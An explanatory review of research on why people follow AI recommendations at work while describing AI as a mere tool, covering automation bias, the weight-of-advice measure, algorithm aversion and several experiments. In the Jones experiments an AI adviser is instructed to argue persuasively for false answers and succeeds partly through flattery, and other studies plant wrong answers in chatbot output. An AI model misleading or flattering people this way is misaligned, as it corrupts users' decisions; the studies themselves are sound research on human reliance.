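# Why people defer to AI recommendations at work while calling AI a mere tool

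## What deference to AI means and how it is measured

A person defers to AI when they adopt its recommendation in place of the judgement they would otherwise have made. This happens in firms, hospitals and courts, where the official position is usually that humans make the decisions and use the software's output as information. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, called its software for predicting how long patients need nursing care a guide, but former employees described pressure to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied gaps between what people say about software and how they use it. Some people follow software they say they distrust, while others speak well of it and then ignore it.

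### Trust, reliance and automation bias

"Trust" can refer to what people say or to what they do. *Stated trust* is what people say about an AI's reliability or role in surveys, interviews or public statements. *Revealed trust* is how far their decisions follow the AI's advice, whatever they say about it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily researchers confuse the two by comparing two experiments that both set out to measure trust. (XAI is explainable AI, the attempt to make AI outputs understandable to their users.) The first experiment counted how often people accepted a program's judgement of whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations raised trust. The second gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that explanations made no difference. These results may not conflict, since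 the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

Their solution is to use "trust" for the attitude and *reliance* for the behaviour of acting on advice. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. In a 2003 experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

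*Overreliance* is following advice more than its accuracy justifies, typically by accepting wrong advice. People can also rely on advice too little. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and *automation neglect* is giving an AI's signal less weight than its accuracy deserves. Neglect does not require a dislike of machines, since a person may be sticking to a first opinion. An *override* is any decision, good or bad, that goes against the AI's recommendation.

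*Automation bias* is the tendency to use an automated output as a substitute for checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In a laboratory experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka found that people missed events an automated aid failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions. *Automation*, her report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes 80 students doing a simplified flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka's team told these students that the gauges were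 always right but the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Participants later estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, but it was actually 94%. Their stated trust was therefore too low, even though the trust revealed by their behavior was far too high on the events where the aid failed.

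### The weight of advice

For judgements that come as numbers, researchers can measure reliance case by case. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a project to cost 100, software predicts 160, and the manager settles on 130. The weight given to the advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the advice and 1 if the manager adopts it fully.

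*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes some problems with the measure. It is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers often trim such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted. When the first estimate is close to the advice, a trivial change can produce a high score. For example, a manager who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 104 scores 2.

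In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) start from the standard view that a person should give a weight of 0.5 to advice from one other randomly chosen person. Neither can be presumed the better judge, so they should average their estimates. In practice, people move only about 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the two judges being equally good, and an AI may be much better than the person it advises. Suppose that both make unbiased estimates (neither too high nor too low on average) and that their errors are independent. Write H for the person's error variance, the average squared error, and A for the AI's. If the person puts weight w on the AI, the error variance of the final estimate is

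(1 − w)² × H + w² × A

and this is smallest when

w = H / (H + A).

Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are then 400 and 100, so the best weight on the AI is 400/500, or 0.8. The manager who moved from 100 to 130 should have moved to 148.

| Weight on the AI | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
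| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

Here, splitting the difference leaves a larger error than copying the AI outright, even though it looks open-minded. The person's own view still has some value, since a weight of 0.8 on the AI's advice leaves a smaller error than a weight of 1.

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34, far below the best weight. The estimate was the average of 314 earlier participants' guesses. If those guesses were unbiased and independent, their average would have 1/314 of the error variance of a single guess, and the best weight on it would be 314/315. People share some of their errors, so the best weight would actually be lower, though still close to 1.

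These results depend heavily on the assumption that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. People and software often read the same file and make some of the same mistakes. If the errors in the 20-and-10 example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI rises from 0.8 to exactly 1, because the person's estimate no longer improves the result. A person who knows something the software never received has good reason to give the AI less weight in cases where that knowledge matters. Nobody knows these variances precisely at work, but a high weight of advice does not prove overreliance, and a weight of 0.5 can be automation neglect.

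### Why agreement does not prove deference

How often staff agree with software does not by itself show how much they defer to it, because two competent judges often agree without any contact. Many workplace decisions are yes or no, such as whether to admit a patient or reject an applicant, so two judges who are both wrong give the same answer. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, with independent errors. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they agree 74% of the time without either influencing the other.

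If the person's errors and the AI's errors are not independent, the two can agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of cases. They agree on 70% if they never err on the same case, and on 90% if the person errs on every case that the AI gets wrong. An auditor could therefore find 90% agreement even if the person never deferred to the AI.

Counting accepted errors can mislead in the same way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. About half used a traditional measure that counts a case as overreliance whenever both the advice and the final decision were wrong. By that measure, the person who is right 80% of the time and has never seen the AI's advice would have an overreliance rate of 20%, because they make the same mistake as the AI in one of every five cases that the AI gets wrong.

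The way out is to record the person's judgement before the advice appears. Cases where the first judgement already matches the advice then drop out, and the disagreements carry the information:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful reliance |
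| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Too little reliance |

Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this two-step procedure. Writing down an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which covers designs that push people to think before they accept advice, among the measures that improved people's use of AI. Laboratory experiments may therefore measure less deference than occurs in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices rather than people doing their own jobs, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the numbers to workplaces.

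Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the AI's estimate was also wrong. Part of that 7% could be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task and an expert may give a different figure two weeks later even without AI.

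Outside experiments, employers seldom record what staff thought before seeing an AI recommendation, so researchers who study real workplaces need a substitute, such as comparing people who received the advice with similar people who did not.

### From cockpits to forecasts

The study of automation bias began in aviation. By the mid-1990s, computers on airliners were navigating, calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, were already using the term "automation bias" and looking for countermeasures. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether countermeasures reduced two kinds of error, following wrong instructions and missing unannounced events. Adding a co-pilot, displaying a "verify" prompt and telling participants in training that they must verify every instruction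 reduced neither. Participants who were explicitly taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six against 3.84 after the normal training, but still missed as many unannounced events.

Professional pilots also deferred to automation. Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Organisations may therefore not get careful checking just by adding responsibility for it to a job description.

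A separate line of research started from the opposite complaint, that people rely too little on statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and parole violations better than human judges did. Later reviews supported his conclusion, but experts still preferred their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some had first seen 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.

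In this forecasting task, the model's predictions were more accurate than the humans', with a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes against 0.16. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. In three of the four, the effect was statistically significant even among people who had seen the model outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing it err. Participants who had seen the model perform said they were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human's, but most then bet on the human.

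The same team soon found a way to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. At work, staff nearly always have the right to adjust or reject a recommendation, and having that right may make them comfortable following it, even if they barely use the right.

Four years after the first aversion paper, Logg and colleagues reported an apparent preference for algorithmic advice. They gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. Participants who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The pattern also held for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict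 the attraction result expected aversion, on average.

The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in the aversion studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. The alternative also matters. 88% of Logg's participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy national-security professionals, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm they ended up less accurate than lay people. Results from lay people may not apply to deference at work, because the people who make workplace decisions usually have experience and an opinion of their own.

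### Formal and effective authority

These experiments measure how far one person's judgment moves. Identifying who decided also requires a distinction from economics, made by Aghion and Tirole (1997) in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, as given by law, contract or job description. *Effective authority*, which they call "real authority", is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right.

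In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A boss may have the right to overrule a subordinate, but learning enough to do so takes effort. A boss who has not made that effort will often do better to approve the better-informed subordinate's proposal than to guess. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that affect how much real authority subordinates have, including overload and the urgency of the decision, which are both common on hospital wards and in claims departments.

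The argument mostly carries over when the subordinate is software. A reviewer who studies one file in ten and signs the other nine without studying them has formal authority over all ten but effective authority over only one. Detecting this requires knowing whether a different recommendation would have led to a different outcome. A low override rate is not enough evidence, because a well-informed reviewer may consistently agree with good recommendations.

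The analogy with a subordinate is imperfect because a scoring model doesn't have interests or take initiative in the ordinary sense. When a reviewer gives up effective authority, some of it may pass to the people who chose the model's training data, set its cut-off score or told staff how closely to follow it.

### Explanations to test against the cases

At least five things could make people defer. They can operate together, but they predict different behaviour.

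1. Reduced checking. People stop looking at other evidence once a recommendation is on the screen. Skitka found support for this in three further studies, where participants read written scenarios that gave the automated reading and the gauge reading equal prominence and stated how reliable each was. The general preference for automation disappeared. The students in the simulator had apparently failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. If this explanation is right, putting contrary evidence in front of people should reduce their errors.

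2. Sensible use of a better adviser. Skitka's students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it, for all the errors it led them into. People who defer for this reason should follow accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, and should depart from the advice where they have good information that it is wrong.

3. Blame protection, which is the reduced penalty for a mistake when the decision agreed with the recommendation. A nurse who overrides the software and is wrong has to explain the override. A nurse who follows it and is wrong can point to the screen. Here deference should grow when someone will review the decision afterwards, even among people who privately doubt the advice.

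4. Workload and targets. Under time limits, the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues leaned more heavily on the AI. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but their estimates in those cases landed further from the truth. Managers can also make agreement with the software a target in its own right, and then the employee's opinion of the software hardly matters.

5. AI shaping the options before anyone chooses. A recruiter who picks freely among ten candidates may be picking from a list that software cut down from 500. The weight of advice cannot register this, because the recruiter never formed a first judgement of the other 490.

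Why people call the software a mere tool is a separate question, with at least three possible answers. One is that they may sincerely believe it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots in the cockpit study, when describing how they had reached their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Someone who followed a recommendation without checking it can likewise honestly remember checking it.

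Reputation is another motive for understating reliance on AI. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Firms seem to know that their customers think this way. Logg and colleagues mention Stitch Fix, a clothing company that combines algorithms with human judgement and puts a personal note from a stylist in each shipment. Where AI is fashionable, reputation can have the opposite effect, and a company may claim to rely on AI more than its staff actually do.

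The remaining motive is legal. Rosbach and colleagues note that liability for a machine's errors is unsettled in medicine, and using AI as decision support leaves ultimate responsibility with the doctor. A hospital or an insurer thus has a reason to describe its software as advisory, regardless of how clinicians use it. That description concerns formal authority, so it can be accurate even if no clinician in the organisation has ever overridden the software.

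## Experiments in which people distrust an AI adviser and follow it anyway

Volunteers in an experiment have little reason to play down how closely they follow software, since no customer or court will ask about their answers. Experiments can therefore show whether the trust people report differs from the trust their choices reveal, even when they have no motive to hide the difference. The two sometimes differ, though by less than the most striking figures suggest.

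### An adviser with four wrong answers behind it

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that the average participant in the first experiment got 49% right, about what guessing would achieve. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes at a time, and answered them again.

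In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer they assigned, true or false. They described it to participants only as "an advisor" that "may not always be correct". In the first four conversations of the first experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against each participant's first answer, which made it right for about half of them, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

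The first experiment had 123 psychology students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, as did 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time. Among students whose adviser had been wrong all four times, 61% still switched. This last group then rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They had noticed its errors, and rated how often it had said something wrong at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

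Some of that 61% has nothing to do with deference. The fifth question was the one the student had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of only 21%, and people with no firm view often change their answer for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of such chance switching as

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.21 this comes to about 40%, so the adviser's influence accounts for roughly 21 of the 61 percentage points. The group was also small. With 37 students, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 45% to 77%. And students gave their ratings after the fifth conversation, when some of them had just found out that the adviser had misled them yet again.

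Even so, 21 points is a lot for an adviser with that record. On a two-choice question, a student who disagrees with an adviser that is always wrong must be right. Four wrong answers out of four don't guarantee a fifth, but Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown success rate from a short record, puts the chance that the next answer is correct at (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in six. Students who went by the record alone would never have switched. Those who switched probably did so because the adviser also gave them arguments, on a subject where they knew too little to find the flaw.

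### What feedback changed

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, who were never told the correct answers. They switched 90% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong, so its record made no difference to how much they relied on it. They did suspect some errors, though, since they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7).

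In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also changed the fifth question to the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. Because the adviser still always disagreed with the student, it was always wrong on this question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if adviser had been right four times | Switched if adviser had been wrong four times |
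|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least confident | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Least confident | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Most confident, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Most confident, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% and the 21% both come from students who had seen the adviser fail four times and had received feedback each time. Students with no real view of their own kept listening to the discredited adviser, while those who were nearly certain of their answer mostly ignored it. The 21% for the nearly certain students was not reliably above the 3% or so expected by chance. This pattern suggests that experience may not teach people when to ignore a bad system, because they tend to seek advice on questions where they have no firm view.

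The 67% of students who switched gave up a correct answer that they were almost sure of, but they had good reason to. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In the earlier conversations, these students had learned that they were wrong on two of four questions they had felt sure about, while the adviser was right on all four. Switching led to an error only because the researchers had changed the adviser's behaviour without telling anyone.

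Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. It would be harsh to call these students irrational, since nobody had told them that the adviser was failing, but they did have some evidence of it. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. They rejected many of its false claims but did not hold those claims against it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

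Much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation switched answers, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line message stating the supposed correct answer. Of the tactics the researchers coded, flattery was most consistently associated with success. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may partly be a sign that the conversation was already going well.

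### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited Americans online and had some of them act as advisers, with the same instructions as the AI to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's existing view. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83% for the AI and 50% for the human advisers.

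The AI's advantage in the experiment seems to have come from what it wrote, not from people trusting machines more than people. Participants were not told whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Of those talking to the AI, 94% guessed correctly, while those talking to a human were split almost evenly. Those who thought their human adviser was an AI were about as likely to switch answers as the rest. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had found the questions as hard as everyone else. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were defending the right answer, including the claim that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". For a workplace, it would be fairer to compare the AI with an experienced colleague.

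A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, participants switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Stated trust followed the same pattern. The AI's reliability rating rose from 4.0 to 5.4, while the humans' rose from 3.8 to 4.3.

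Agreement with the AI was high from the first conversation, before it had any track record, and a good record raised it only slightly. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they learn of errors. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, though somebody has to point out the errors.

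### Preferences, questionnaires and behaviour

Many surveys ask people whether they prefer advice from a person or an algorithm. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, tested whether this preference predicts how persuasive people find the advice. In two studies, participants forecast geopolitical events and could revise their forecasts after seeing advice. They said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, and in the second study they preferred a blend of the two to either alone. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A manager who says they prefer a human analyst's forecast may therefore give a program's forecast just as much weight.

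The difference between choosing an adviser and using one may also explain some contradictions in earlier research. Feedback on results led people to prefer human forecasts to algorithmic ones in studies where they predicted an outcome from a set of clues, but it had the opposite effect in studies where they extended a series of past values, such as monthly sales. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets point out that the first group of studies asked people which source they preferred, while the second measured how they used advice.

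Trust questionnaires predict behaviour better than questions about preference do. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents of evidence. Participants could either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. People who reported more trust in the system used its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means that trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so trust could have influenced their use of the verdicts or the reverse.

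Warren and colleagues report a clearly positive correlation between trust and agreement overall, but negative correlations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35) within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. Both results can hold only if the groups differ sharply in both trust and agreement. However, the groups used the AI's verdict at similar rates (52%, 58% and 54% of the time), and the type of explanation had no effect on trust. Either the overall correlation or the group correlations therefore probably have the wrong sign. The positive correlation fits the other results better, since people with less trust relied more on the documents and less on the AI's explanations.

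Warren's participants were also fairly discerning, using the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The evidence was one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. These results support the idea that people often defer because they don't check the evidence.

Trust can predict reliance in one experiment while people in another follow an adviser they rate at 2.5 out of 7, because a correlation between the two means only that those who trust more also follow more. This was true of the groups in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students followed the lowest-rated adviser least. The correlation doesn't measure the overall level of reliance, which can be too high for everyone. An employer could use a trust questionnaire to guess which staff follow the software most closely and still badly misjudge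 how closely they all follow it.

Convenience can raise reliance without raising trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they used AI more, because it was always available and they could ask without being judged. One called AI "terrible at math" and also the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the study relied on the students' accounts of their own habits. But employees who don't want to look ignorant in front of a manager have a similar reason to ask AI instead.

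### "Cognitive surrender"

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to deal with the adviser and earned nothing extra for being right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult an AI, and in one study paid them for correct answers. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

The researchers used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

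In Study 1, 121 of the 359 laboratory participants had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's studies, people given a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

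Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot changed someone's mind, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway and Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer before the advice. A better comparison is with the group that had no chatbot, which got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so the drop on the puzzles where they consulted it was about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). This means that bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of consultations, well short of four-fifths.

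Participants had full formal authority, since they could type any answer they liked. Effective authority, meaning who in effect decided, can also be measured because chance determined the advice. The gap between 71.0% and 31.5% implies that whether the participant was right depended on the chatbot's answer for about 40% of all puzzles, and for about three-quarters of those where the participant consulted it.

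Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% on average against 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. Doubt normally prompts people to check, so misplaced confidence makes errors harder to catch.

Stated trust predicted behaviour here as well. In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for each standard deviation increase in people's scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

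Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was available, people with the time limit got 38.9% of puzzles right, compared with 51.9% for those without it. Unlike the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues, they did not rely noticeably more on the AI under time pressure, following wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. In the combined data, the limit also reduced how often people rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer, by about 12 percentage points to 6.2% of cases.

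Money and feedback had a larger effect. In Study 3, with 450 online participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The same people received both the payment and the feedback, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

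### Whether following was reasonable

There is a strong case that following the AI in these experiments was not a failure of judgement. When a system is usually right, checking every answer takes effort and seldom changes anything, and a person who follows it without checking may do better than one who tries to pick out its mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their participants had good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve short arithmetic puzzles, and could not know about the hidden instructions. If the chatbot was right half the time, participants' accuracy of 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong averages about 51%, slightly better than the 45.8% that people managed alone.

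Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, try to answer the objection by using an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of their questions wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which seldom appear in the text that language models learn from. In all five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, people could decline to answer.

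In the first study, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A repeat of the experiment with prepared wrong answers produced a larger drop, from 44% to 3%. The second study also measured accuracy and confidence. Without payment, participants who could consult the AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those who could not, yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6.

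Other participants in that study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above one half. Those with access to the AI declined 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time, so they lost about six cents per question, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

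These results show that the advice did harm, but they only partly answer the objection. Relying on an AI's advice can be a sensible policy even if it fails on questions that researchers chose to make it fail. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so it was not foolish to expect an AI to know about a well-known film.

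The effect of payment in the later studies is better evidence that some of the deference was avoidable. In the third study, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. The paid participants were right 16% of the time and the unpaid ones 11%. Payment made no difference to accuracy among people without AI, so it had not simply made everyone try harder and remember more. The AI was no better for paid participants, so they must have been drawing on doubts or memories that the unpaid participants also had but did not use. In the fourth study, which displayed the advice automatically, as many search engines and office programs do, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

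However, payment did not restore participants' willingness to say "I don't know". In the third study, paid participants declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but this prediction failed in all three studies that tested it. Payment increased how often participants declined only slightly or not at all, with or without AI.

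The best answer to the objection is still the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, because those students followed the adviser again after seeing proof that it had been wrong four times in a row. But the experiment tested one group of 37 students on a question they knew almost nothing about. The wider evidence supports the more modest criticism that people reasonably expect AI to be right at first but then adjust that expectation too little, especially when nothing forces them to notice its errors.

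### From volunteers to employees

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Most of the other participants in these studies were online volunteers. Few participants probably had much at stake in solving a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Professionals might check more carefully when a patient or a large loan is involved, and their knowledge might help too. Jones and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about someone with 20 years in the job.

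The volunteers also had no manager tracking how often they agreed with the AI or asking them to justify an override, so these experiments cannot test whether people defer to protect themselves from blame or to meet targets. Those pressures could push an employee to follow advice that a volunteer would have rejected, but accountability could also make people check the advice more.

The error rates also do not apply to workplaces. The researchers made their advisers wrong far more often than a firm would tolerate, so the figures show how people respond to bad advice, not how often workers act on it. An employee who has used a system for years and seldom seen it fail may be less alert to a mistake than a student who has just started using it. Or the employee may have learned where the system tends to fail, which participants had no time to do in five short conversations.

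Feedback is probably the largest difference. Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. At work, people may learn the outcome months later, after other causes have affected it, or never. A lender does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The second experiment is the closest laboratory match for decisions like that. Its students followed an adviser that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right.

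## Doctors given wrong diagnoses by a chatbot

The volunteers in the puzzle experiments often knew too little to catch a persuasive adviser's mistakes. Doctors should be better able to catch such mistakes, since diagnosis is their job and they are responsible for the result. In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how well doctors handle a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. The journal NEJM AI published the trial as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

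### The trial in Pakistan

The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. They could use the usual medical references and could choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

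For each patient, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned one point for each plausible diagnosis or correct finding, and up to one point for each next step. The final diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and 0 otherwise. The score for each case was the percentage of available points they earned, so it depended heavily on the final diagnosis. The three physicians who graded the answers did not know which doctors had received the flawed advice.

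Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Even the low end of these ranges would mean many missed diagnoses. The ranges don't account for the researchers' choice of cases and errors, and cruder errors would presumably have done less damage.

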